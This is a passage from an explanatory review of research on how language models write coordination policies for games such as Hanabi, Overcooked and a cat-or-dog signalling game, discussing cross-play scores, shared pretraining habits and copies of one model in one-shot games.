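where a_code is the action that the code policy would take in local history h. The average runs over the histories that the network itself reaches, and λ is 0.2. If the network gives the code policy's action a probability of 0.9, the extra penalty is about 0.02. If it gives that action a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.92. The network can still depart from the code where another action earns enough, but among actions that are equally good it has a reason to choose the one that the written conventions recommend.

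The version based on GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.2 points lower in self-play than high-entropy training alone, but more than 17 points higher when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot. It also scored higher with Will-Hanabi than that bot does with itself. Training still uses the self-play loss, so maximising the team's own return does not prevent compatibility with a known group of partners if something else selects the convention. However, someone has to know which conventions the partners use and write them down.

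### Shared pretraining

The six runs of a model share all the weights it learned in pretraining, so they are not six independent designers. The model could therefore serve the same purpose as the random network that all of Treutlein and colleagues' runs consulted. If every run tends to list the options in the same order, "take the first" becomes the kind of common label that the problem was meant to rule out.

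Rewording the prompts seems to make language models' answers only a little less similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers from 42 models on a similarity scale where identical answers score 1. Answers to the same prompt averaged 0.821, and answers to paraphrases of it averaged 0.781. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that answers to the same prompt score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ, so these figures overstate the agreement.

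Pairing different models is a stronger test, but companies may train them on much the same text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models probably learn during pretraining to give uniform answers, and that later training only reveals or amplifies the tendency. By prompting alone, they produced the same uniformity in models that had no later training.

Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models already knew the tasks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens or describe their coordination problems. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but none of the four models tested could draw one exactly. In Hanabi, the models recalled 83% to 89% of the H-group material and solved 42% to 75% of the worked examples. In the two kitchens the researchers designed themselves, GPT-6 Astra's policies also kept most of their self-play score across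 runs, falling from 74 to 66 in Block Grid and from 81 to 77 in Pipeline Cook.

These checks make it unlikely that the models were reproducing memorised solutions. They provide little evidence about shared habits, because copies of a model may number the counters in a kitchen the same way even if the model has never seen that kitchen. A more direct test would follow Treutlein and colleagues and give every run its own random labels for recipes, positions and actions.

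Chirra and colleagues concede that shared knowledge may help, but reply that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean when they cooperate with strangers. This is a good reason to allow such knowledge in an agent meant for human partners. Allowing it also changes the problem from finding a policy that works without common labels to using common labels well. The agent and the person must then share those labels. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that cooperation with people may fail if different options stand out to models and humans. Chirra and colleagues used bots in place of people, and they caution against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with humans in the real world.

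### Older models in the cat-or-dog game

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found much worse coordination with older models, which wrote each policy in one attempt without feedback. The prompt explained cross-play and asked for a high cross-play score. One task was the original cat-or-dog game, where revealing the pet is the safe option and earns 5.

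| Model | Self-play | Other runs of the same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

The third column is based on only three pairs of runs per model, but the first two rows illustrate the objection about shared pretraining. Gemini 3 Pro's runs all used the same arbitrary code, so they agreed perfectly with one another but lost points with all other partners. A test that paired only runs of the same model would have given it a perfect score.

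Many policies paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in its list. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean cat. Even an agreed alphabetical rule would depend on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). When the models chose single moves instead of writing programs, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 used opposite codes, and each described its own as the usual or natural one.

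A shared habit can also help players coordinate. In another small game, two incompatible codes each earn 10 if both players use the same one, and a safe option earns 8. The cards were labelled 1 and 2 and the actions A and C, so matching them in order was the obvious code, and policies written by different language models averaged 9.53. Training methods that ignore labels would produce policies that earn 8.

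Instructing these models to do well in cross-play was evidently not enough. Hayler and colleagues then added a short principle, which was to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. In the cat-or-dog game, the average score between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. In a similar ten-round game, where partners can build a convention as they play, the principle made the models too cautious. Scores between runs of the same model fell from 76 to 40, less than the 50 available from revealing every time.

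Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger models and repeated revision. Model strength alone accounts for a lot, because policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single reply beat the best trained networks across runs in nine of ten tasks. But a more capable model is not always a safer partner. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose single moves in the cat-or-dog game, it revealed the pet at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 never revealed the pet at its lowest reasoning setting but revealed it 74% of the time at its highest. The tasks also differ, because a cook can notice that a signal has failed and try another, while the cat-or-dog game ends after Bob's only guess.

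### Copies of one model in one-shot games

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, removed all feedback. They told each of 13 models that the other players were copies of itself, then had the copies choose once, simultaneously and without communication. Some of the games involve conflicting interests, so not all are cooperative tasks in the sense used so far. A score of 1 marks the best joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst outcome.

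Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of seven types of two-player game. Most smaller models also did better than the equilibrium when the players had to match, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. The two taxis that run the same program have this problem too, because any reasoning that leads one copy to the work trip also leads the other there. Knowing that the partner reasons the same way helps the players match but gives them no way to divide the roles.

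In games with four to six players split into two teams, with three actions each, most models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the smaller models in these team games because running the two commercial ones would have cost too much.
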